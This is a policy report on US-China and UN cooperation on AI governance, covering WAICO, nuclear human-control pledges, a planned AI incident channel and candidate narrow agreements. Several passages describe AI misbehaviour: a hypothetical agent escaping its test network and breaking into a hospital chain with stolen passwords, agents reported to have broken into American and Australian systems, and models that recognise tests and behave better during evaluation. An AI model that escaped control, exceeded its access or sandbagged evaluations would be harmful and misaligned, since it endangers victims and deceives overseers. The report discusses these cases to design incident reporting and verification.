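The ITU set up the second group in late 2020 with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme. The group collected examples of AI for floods, landslides, avalanches, locusts and other hazards, and wrote reports on data, modelling and how to communicate warnings. A specialist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led the team on tsunamis. In 2024 the agencies also turned this group into a continuing initiative.

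NASA's own tsunami system is the best example of a tool that went into use. It detects tsunamis from the disturbances they cause in satellite navigation signals high in the atmosphere. NASA added an AI component in July 2025, one day before a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. The system alerted specialists about 20 minutes after the quake and confirmed a tsunami at least half an hour before it reached Hawaii. But NASA built and paid for the system, which would probably exist without the UN group.

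China also worked mainly through its own agency. In July 2025, its weather service launched MAZU, an AI warning package, as a contribution to a UN campaign for early warnings, and reported trials in 35 countries.

The older exchange of weather data has done more for AI than either group. WMO members have shared their observations since the 1960s, including during the Cold War, with world centres in Washington and Moscow from the start and later in Beijing. European forecasters combined decades of measurements into a free record of past weather. Huawei and Google DeepMind both trained AI forecasting models on this record, and the European forecasting centre now displays results from both companies' models side by side.

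Nobody planned the sharing of weather data as AI cooperation. It works because a forecast for Shanghai or San Francisco needs readings from far outside the country, and a government that stopped sharing would risk losing other countries' data. Hospitals don't depend on each other's medical images in this way, since a Chinese hospital loses nothing when an American one doesn't share its scans.

### What the American withdrawals changed

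The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. It still owed about $260 million in dues, so the WHO had reason to question whether the country had met the terms for leaving. Its exit from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, does not take effect until 31 December 2026. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to stop taking part in or funding 66 other organisations as far as the law allows. They include the UN's training institute, UNITAR, and the UN University, both of which teach officials about AI. The ITU and the WMO are not on the list.

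Cooperation on AI in health began to suffer before the United States formally left the WHO. In January 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told its staff to stop working with the organization. That May, expecting to lose its largest donor, the WHO approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than it had planned. China promised it $500 million over five years. The effect on AI projects is hard to separate from the general cuts, but the WHO now has to write guidance for regulators without the government that oversees the largest market for medical devices. American companies and universities can still send experts.

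UNESCO's work on AI consists mainly of a 2021 recommendation on ethics and help for governments that want to apply it. The United States wasn't a member when UNESCO adopted the recommendation, so the US departure mainly means the loss of funding and a critic.

Work on technical standards has continued almost unaffected. SC 42 isn't a UN body, and its American member is ANSI, a private institute, so a US president can't withdraw from it by notifying the Secretary-General. ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027. The committee has also started work on how to report AI incidents, which would be useful to governments even if they agreed on nothing else.

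### Training and access

Developing countries want people who can build and check AI, and computers for them to use. Both powers offer help, but almost always separately.

China promised ten AI workshops for developing countries in a plan it announced in September 2024. In July 2026 Xi Jinping offered 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided these equally among the 118 states that had no part in the earlier AI initiatives, each would get about eight places a year. That could help a small regulator considerably, but it would hardly change a country's technology industry.

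American help has moved from aid towards exports. The $100 million partnership of 2024 paid for training and access to models. A programme that Trump ordered in July 2025 instead supports packages of American chips, models and security tools, with federal loans and guarantees for some buyers. The administration would argue that a working data centre is more useful than a seminar. That is often true for countries with money and reliable electricity, but many of the countries furthest behind have neither.

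The UN has tried to raise a common fund. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, which he noted was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. A shared fund would let a country accept help without appearing to align itself with one power. For that reason, the rival powers may prefer to give aid directly.

In 2024 ICAS, a research institute in Washington that studies relations with China, argued that the American and Chinese governments should work together on AI for schools and medicine in poor countries. It thought this practical work would also keep them talking about harder subjects. The smallpox campaign succeeded through similar cooperation between rivals. In AI, however, each power now offers its own programme, and the training often prepares people to use the donor's products.

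This is mostly a contest for allies, but it can still help the countries concerned. They may get more from two competing offers than from a joint programme that neither rival cares much about, as long as they can accept both offers.

### China builds its own organisation

In August 2026 the United States began to question that last condition, because China had founded its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. A Council will make its decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives its three priorities as training, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role.

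*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that the alliance reached 38 members within about a month. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. The members have roughly two fifths of the world's population, and more than 40% of those people live in China.

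WAICO was still not operating late in the year, though preparations were continuing. China became the first of the 38 founding members to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Xi presented WAICO as a response to calls from developing countries. Guterres attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). An Asian diplomat was less enthusiastic, telling Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", as reported in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

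China's decision to found a separate body with headquarters in Shanghai is in some tension with its wish to put the UN at the centre. As host, China can shape the agenda and choose many of the staff, which it can't do at the UN in New York. But China was not the first to use this tactic. Mishra (2024), in *From Competition to Cooperation*, points out that rich democracies led the G7's AI process and the Global Partnership on AI, which had both left China out. He uses Robert Keohane's term "contested multilateralism" to describe how states dissatisfied with one institution shift to another or build a competitor.

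The American reply came in a draft State Department letter. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report, says the letter was addressed to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. Any that also joined China's framework could expect to be excluded from the American-led coalition, which includes Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. Kazakhstan, which has minerals the United States wants, was the only country known to have joined both.

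The administration's argument is reasonable for supply chains, because a group that plans how to keep chips and minerals from a rival can't easily include that rival's partners. The argument is much weaker for training courses or test methods, where one country's participation takes nothing from another's. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), answered that each country has the right to choose its partners.

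The United States tried something similar in 2015, when it urged allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China was founding. Britain, France and Germany joined anyway, and the bank later financed projects jointly with the World Bank. But the bank had $100 billion in authorised capital to attract members, while WAICO has so far offered mainly training and contacts.

Joining WAICO hasn't made its members vote with China either. Zambia, a founding member, abstained in November on the Russian text that China supported. WAICO's core members are closer to China. All nine governments named in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, a declaration by a security bloc that China and Russia lead, have joined WAICO. India belongs to the bloc but isn't named in the declaration or listed as a WAICO member.

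Direct talks continued despite the quarrel over membership. About a month after Reuters saw the draft letter, the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on both countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as People's Daily's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

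The greater risk is to the technical work. WAICO's Council may create working groups, and SESEC asks whether members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. The groups could give poorer members a stronger voice in SC 42 by preparing proposals for it. But if they write separate specifications and China ties its training and equipment to them, companies may have to meet two sets of rules, which would be hardest for the countries with the fewest engineers.

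## Nuclear control and AI incidents: from two-power deals to wider agreements

The United States and China have made some of their most specific promises on AI directly to each other. In November 2024 they agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both subjects affect other countries too, but neither promise has yet led to a wider agreement that both powers accept.

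### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, according to the White House and the Chinese summary of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had been asking China and Russia to match it.

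Both countries probably gave up little by making this promise, because it covers only the final decision. Software could still detect incoming missiles, rank targets and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might simply approve the recommendation. Both powers may also want AI in these systems. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban unrealistic and wants the two governments to weigh the possible benefits as well.

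In autumn 2025 a group of countries without nuclear weapons, including Mexico, proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems. They asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of those systems until the weapons are eliminated. The First Committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and most of the other nuclear powers opposed it or abstained.

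The United States affirmed human control in Lima and voted against a UN resolution on it a year later. These positions can be compatible, because the Lima sentence covers only the decision to launch, while the resolution covered the sensors, data links and software that support it. A government could sincerely intend to leave the launch order to a person and still refuse to discuss its early-warning software at the UN. Russia may have a further reason for caution, because the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service.

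The Lima statement also gave the United States a promise in return from China, whose missiles can reach American cities. Most of the countries that voted for the resolution have no nuclear weapons, so they could not offer a similar promise. They also want disarmament, and nuclear powers tend to resist texts that tie a technical safeguard to that demand. The General Assembly often returns to a subject with stronger wording, whereas two presidents can quietly stop repeating a joint statement.

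A simpler explanation is that the American government had changed. Biden's administration agreed to the Lima sentence, while Trump's cast the vote at a time when it was opposing UN texts on many subjects. That probably explains part of the American vote, but not the reluctance of the other nuclear powers.

### An understanding without a text

Trump's administration has since described a broader understanding with China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

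Bessent described the understanding in two ways during the interview, first saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". An army that let a drone choose its own target would break the first rule but could keep the second if a general had ordered the offensive. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since the person who switches a system on is involved in whatever it does later. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

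Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding. The timing of the talks partly supports his view, since the leaders discussed military AI three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. But the understanding didn't change the American position in Geneva, where US diplomats were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons that same week. Other governments also can't sign or copy the understanding, because it has no text.

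Sun proposes that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima sentence, and then promote joint statements at the UN. The first step has a precedent. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated this declaration in 2021, and all five permanent members of the Security Council adopted it on 3 January 2022.

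Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin soon raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. Five powers had endorsed the sentence by then, up from two, but this did not stop Russia from making nuclear threats. The sentence was still of some use afterwards, since by the American account Biden and Xi repeated it in November 2022 while opposing the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. A commitment to human control over nuclear weapons should be easier to extend to all five powers, because four of them had made one in some form by the end of 2024.

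### One agreement in two versions

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, after Trump's visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials then discussed early warnings of AI threats in New York, just before the September summit.

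The White House published the American version late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its version the next day, as the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages.

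| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the dialogue** | "established" | "agree on the establishment of" |
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
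| **Channel** | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text never uses the term. The wording could matter because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. If an ordinary chatbot caused an accident, an official who didn't want to report it could argue that it wasn't an "SI incident".

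The other differences are smaller. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted their earlier talks as the first exchange.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange, but the two presidents are unlikely to have settled practical details such as who staffs a night desk.

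The channel was still a plan in mid-November. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would set up rapid warnings of serious incidents, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). They also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to another EconoTimes article, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent expected to discuss testing models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

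### What the texts leave open

Neither text specifies:

- which incidents qualify, and how serious they must be
- which office sends and receives notices
- how soon a notice is due, and what it must contain
- what the recipient should do, and whether it may warn allies or companies

Choosing the office is difficult because economic officials led the American side of the talks, but the Treasury does not run the country's cyber defences. The two militaries also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI agent broke into an air-defence network, officials would first have to decide which line to use.

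A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. It had suspended several military channels the previous August over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Chinese leaders have been most inclined to cut such lines when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine test messages would help build that habit, particularly if officials kept sending them during disputes over chips or Taiwan.

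### One warning, hour by hour

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent, and that the channel is open and has agreed rules.

1. **Hour 0.** An engineer sees that the agent has left its test network and is using stolen passwords on the computers of an American hospital chain. The company cuts the connection, but can't be sure that the agent left no copies behind.
2. **Hour 2.** The company tells a Chinese regulator.
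3. **Hour 4.** A duty officer compares the report with a list of incidents that both governments have agreed to disclose. Unauthorised access to a foreign hospital is on the list, so the officer doesn't need a minister's permission to send a notice.
4. **Hour 5.** The notice gives the time, the hospital chain, the internet addresses that the agent used and the steps the company has taken. It adds that no official ordered the intrusion and states what the company still doesn't know. It leaves out the model's design.
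5. **Hour 6.** An American officer acknowledges the notice. Specialists compare the addresses with the hospital's records, and the hospital blocks them and searches for copies.
6. **Hour 8.** The specialists ask whether the agent reached anyone else. American commanders, who might have suspected a Chinese attack, hold off any response while they wait.
7. **Day 1 and after.** The Chinese officer sends an update, and a month later both governments receive a report on the cause.

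The second step is probably the weakest, because a channel between governments doesn't help if the company keeps quiet. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September an intrusion into the country's health database that had happened in June, EconoTimes notes. Each government would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents within hours.

The Americans would also have to decide whether to believe the notice, since a government could call a deliberate attack an accident. Suppose that, without a notice, they would put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60%. Suppose also that a government would send a notice before anyone detected the incident in 50% of real accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, since a government running a secret operation rarely draws attention to it. An early notice would then be ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack,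 and it would lower the estimate from 60% to about 13%.

A late message is much less persuasive, because a guilty government has a strong reason to claim an accident once the Americans have found the intrusion. If a guilty government claimed an accident in 50% of cases and an innocent one in 90%, the estimated chance of guilt would fall only to about 45%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an innocent government gains by reporting quickly, even before it knows the cause.

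In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### A common definition of an incident

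Two days before the White House published its text, four guests at the Security Council made more detailed proposals, according to a Xinhua summary. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new threats. Dario Amodei wanted to limit notices to incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents had done.

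These proposals combine urgent warnings with records for research, which need different rules. A warning has to arrive within hours, and the sender will include more if the recipient keeps it confidential. A record that helps researchers prevent the next accident can take weeks, but it should reach researchers everywhere. Delangue's full records would be excellent for research, but they could also teach other attackers how a break-in worked, so someone would have to remove the dangerous details before publishing them.

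Governments already have a definition to build on. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which China has not joined, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. This definition is a sensible basis for statistics but far too broad for an emergency line, because it would include a biased hiring program. It also leaves out an agent that escapes and does no damage, which the OECD calls a hazard.

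The WHO's health regulations offer a better way to set the threshold. Officials answer four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is serious and whether it could spread abroad, and must report it if the answer to any two is yes. For an AI incident, the questions might be whether the system acted against its instructions, whether it reached computers in another country, whether it is still out of control, and whether the victim could mistake it for an attack. In the Hangzhou case, the answer to at least three would be yes. China and the United States could agree on such questions between themselves, or leave them to the standards committee SC 42, where both have votes and engineers have begun work on incident reporting.

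### The nuclear accident convention

The duty to report nuclear accidents shows how such a rule can cover many countries. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for nearly three days. By then, instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Negotiators in Vienna drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in about four weeks that summer. The Soviet Union, the United States and China signed it on 26 September.

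| | The 1986 convention | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | A radioactive release that crosses or may cross a border and could affect safety there | An unauthorised act by an AI system that reaches or may reach computers abroad |
| **Who must hear** | States that are or may be affected, and the IAEA | States that are or may be affected, and a central office |
| **How soon** | "Forthwith" | Within a fixed number of hours |
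| **What to send** | Time, place, likely cause, expected spread and protective measures | Time, systems reached, addresses used and steps to contain it |
| **Who answers** | Named contact points, available at all times | The same |
| **Weapons** | Reports are voluntary | Reports on military systems are voluntary |

The rule in the last row helped make the convention acceptable. Governments have to report accidents at any reactor, including military reactors, but not accidents with nuclear weapons. The five main nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents anyway. An AI convention could also leave out weapons, although officials would find it harder to tell a military model from a civilian one than a warhead from a reactor.

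The negotiators could work quickly because experts at the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in January 1985. Governments had shown little interest until Chernobyl. If an AI disaster created the same urgency, a definition and a reporting form that engineers had already tested could save months.

Another weakness of the convention, which would be worse for AI, is that a government can evidently ignore the duty to report an accident and face few consequences. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, and no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plants were responsible. Other countries could at least detect the cloud, whereas an escaped AI agent leaves traces only in computer records, and the victim may be unable to tell whether a program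 or a person broke in.

The central office matters more as membership grows. Two countries need one line between them, but the 21 members of the G20, the main forum of large economies, would need 210 to connect every pair, and 193 countries would need 18,528. With a central office, each country needs only one line. The IAEA already had staff, laboratories and the trust of both superpowers when it took on this job. No AI body has all three, and the Scientific Panel has no mandate to run an emergency desk.

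Missile launch notices are a second model, in which two powers began and others joined later. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile. In 2002 other governments adopted a similar but voluntary practice in the Hague Code of Conduct, which more than 140 countries have now joined, though China has not. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices required by the 1988 agreement. Each side has satellites that detect launches, so it would know at once if the other had failed to send a notice, but neither has anything comparable for AI.

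### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use the G20, a forum between these two in size. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the country would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States, China, Russia, India and most of the other countries with leading AI companies, so a common incident form would cover nearly all frontier AI. The host country sets the agenda, and Trump and Xi usually have their own reasons to attend. The subjects also overlap with those Bessent wanted to discuss with China, including incident alerts, checks before release and human authority. If a British draft used wording from the two-power talks,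 either government would find it harder to reject as foreign interference.

But G20 declarations are not binding, and members normally adopt them by consensus. In 2019 the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's, and it is hard to name a programme that any member changed as a result. Attendance isn't guaranteed either. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, and Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 meeting in Miami.

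The G20 also has no permanent staff to receive incident notices at any hour. It worked around this lack of staff after the 2008 financial crisis, when its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, where national regulators share information about banks and review one another's rules. An equivalent for AI incidents would need money, a host and American consent, but it would be more useful than another declaration about human oversight. Every member can endorse goals as broad as human oversight and beneficial uses without doing anything. If Britain has to drop parts of the Compact to get it adopted, the part on incidents would be the best one to keep.

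### Countries outside the room

Many governments object to letting Washington and Beijing settle these matters alone. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Frontier AI can damage hospitals and power grids even in countries that can't build it. The two powers might agree on a definition that suits their own companies and present it to other countries as final. Sun denies that cooperation between China and the United States would amount to a "G2", and argues that no framework can work without both. Both are needed, but a framework that includes them can still ignore other countries.

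The best answer to the objection is that two powers can set up a direct line sooner than 193 governments can agree on a definition, which would take years. If a misunderstanding between the two largest AI powers could lead to war, other countries benefit when those two can talk, even if no one else is included. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began as a text by two powers, and other countries won changes before it was final.

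The incidents of 2026 weaken this defence. OpenAI's agents broke into American and Australian systems, not Chinese ones, so a channel to Beijing would not have helped Australia. Allies might expect Washington to pass on what it learns, but neither September text requires it to, and countries in neither camp are the least likely to be told.

The 1986 convention deals with this by giving any state that an accident may affect the right to a warning, however weak that state is. China and the United States could add the same rule to their own channel without waiting for a treaty. American officials would then have to warn Australia as soon as they learned of such an intrusion, even if it had nothing to do with China.

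## Which AI subjects suit a narrow agreement, and how compliance could be checked

A line for reporting AI incidents requires little of either government until something goes wrong. Rivals could also promise in advance to avoid a particular danger, but then each has to keep its word for years and find out whether the other is doing the same. Researchers who compare possible subjects mostly use four criteria:

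- Both rivals want the result.
- Working on it gives neither much help in building more powerful AI.
- Neither has to reveal important secrets.
- Each has some way to check what the other does.

Few subjects meet all four, because governments tend to be most secretive about the AI that their rivals most want to limit.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared interests in what officials and companies write for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models, but no international declarations. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed.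 Two team members then separately judged how much the countries overlapped on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| **Moderate** | Bias; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities; failures in unusual conditions; systems nobody can explain | Testing; outside audits; registration; labels on AI-generated content |
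| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; legal liability; limits on data and computing power |

Among dangerous capabilities, the United States and China overlapped more on chemical and biological weapons than on mass persuasion or loss of human control, but they approached the danger differently. American officials wanted to know how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find online. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals as one of more than 20 kinds of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft, then dropped the reference from a later one.

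The American half of the comparison is badly out of date because it relies heavily on an executive order that Biden signed in 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues expected much of American policy to continue anyway, particularly on technical standards and chip controls. The method also can't show how much either government would give up to reduce a danger, only that people in both countries describe it in similar terms.

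### What rivals can safely work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the dangers of joint work in four areas of research. The 22 researchers, who included Bengio, considered whether such work might advance the most powerful AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They ran no experiments, so their results are expert judgements supported by examples.

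| Area of joint work | Verdict | A main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods of verification** | Less difficult | A partner builds in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| **Shared procedures and standards** | Less difficult | Governments and companies push rules that favour themselves |
| **Shared computers and software** | More difficult | A partner uses them to build harmful systems |
| **Tests of what models can do** | More difficult | Techniques for getting the best out of a model also improve it |

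Procedures were judged favourably because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification was judged favourably because confirming a claim about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it, usually doesn't show anyone how to build a better one. These verdicts mean only that joint work is fairly safe, because Bucknall and colleagues didn't compare the benefits of the four areas.

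More recent work calls for developing checks before governments decide to use them. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown of automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. A 2026 report by IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the American-Chinese dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures, with national AI institutes building the technical capacity together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for many more teams to design systems that could check specific claims, so that governments have several plans to choose from.

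This order of work is sensible because engineers may need years to develop a reliable check, and leaders could want one within weeks of an accident. But having a check available doesn't give either government a reason to accept the limit it would enforce.

### Four candidates

Amodei's appeal to the Security Council in September 2026 contained three proposals, which Xinhua summarised:

1. Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
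2. Systems that let states assess what frontier AI can do and verify one another's commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notices of incidents that matter to global security.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in a worldwide rule. He said that it already tests every model for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*), so the rule would make competitors pay for testing that Anthropic already pays for. This is not an argument against the rule, but it helps explain why a company might propose one.

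The table below gives a rough judgement of two subjects from his list and two others that governments or researchers have proposed.

| Subject | Shared interest | Help to a rival | Secrets exposed | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI-made biological weapons** | High | Low, unless the rivals test together | Few for company rules, many for state laboratories | Company rules, yes; secret state work, hardly |
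| **Common tests for frontier AI** | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Mostly, for models on public sale |
| **Protection of children** | High | Low | Few | Mostly |
| **Limits on very large training runs** | Disputed | Low | Many | Partly |

### Biological weapons

A government would promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons, and to stop companies and individuals under its authority from doing so. The promise about its own conduct adds little to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the promise to stop others could add a good deal if it named specific duties, such as testing new models before release or requiring sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen customers.

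Other countries could read the resulting laws, compare the published test results and ask publicly sold models dangerous questions, but they could not see what happens inside a military laboratory. A government that wanted to cheat could download a free model, remove its safeguards and run it on offline computers. The work might look like vaccine research to an outsider.

Monitoring computing power would not help much either. Biden's order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it set the threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³, a thousand times lower. In training, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. About 29 chips, which fit easily in one room, could therefore complete a run of 10²³ operations in 100 days.

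The ban would therefore work much better against terrorists than against states. The best forum for a ban aimed at terrorists is the Security Council, which could add the new duties to Resolution 1540. The United States might accept this more easily than a new institution, because states would carry out the duties through their own laws, and a Council committee already reviews how they apply the resolution.

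Secret state biological weapons programmes are a subject for the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who have never agreed on inspections. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Software could perhaps search trade records and scientific papers for suspicious patterns, but inspectors would still have to visit suspected laboratories.

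### Common tests for frontier AI

Under a testing agreement, each government would promise that its developers will run an agreed test for a specific ability, such as breaking into a computer network without human help, and report the result in an agreed form. Both rivals gain from results they can compare, so this is partly a coordination problem. It is also partly a collaboration problem, because a developer has a reason to hide a bad result.

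The two governments could share some testing tools and withhold others. Bucknall and colleagues consider it fairly safe to share the software that runs tests, and riskier to share the techniques that testers use to get a model's best performance. For instance, testers found that telling earlier models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. A detailed test for weapons knowledge would also let a weapons maker measure progress.

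Anyone can repeat a published test on a model that is on sale or, like many leading Chinese models, free to download. Models that companies use only internally are much harder to check. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker version, training the model on the test questions, or running the test many times and reporting only the best result. Independent testers with new questions would catch some of this cheating, but they would be less effective against a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. The UN's Scientific Panel has reported this behaviour in some models.

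Siddiqui and colleagues suggest dividing the work between forums. Standards bodies such as ISO would handle reliability and other product safety questions, while the American and Chinese governments would discuss tests for national security risks directly. This division makes sense because ISO's engineers can settle a test procedure by vote, but no government would let them vote on how it tests for cyberweapons. Britain has a broader aim for its G20 presidency. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*).

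### Protection of children

Seventeen countries joined a coalition on children's rights and AI during the Global Dialogue in July 2026. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists Brazil, France, Indonesia, Japan and Kenya among them, but not the United States, China or Russia. Members promised to share evidence and to involve children in designing and overseeing AI systems. Guterres also proposed a pledge that would require companies to prove that any system open to children is safe.

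More than 100 organisations sent governments ten recommendations on the subject that week. "The challenge is no longer knowing what to do," they wrote in a statement published in the campaign group CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. But rivals still need someone to turn a word like "safe" into a commitment that others can check. Governments might promise that chatbots on public sale in their countries will refuse to make sexual images of children and will direct a child who talks about suicide to a person who can help.

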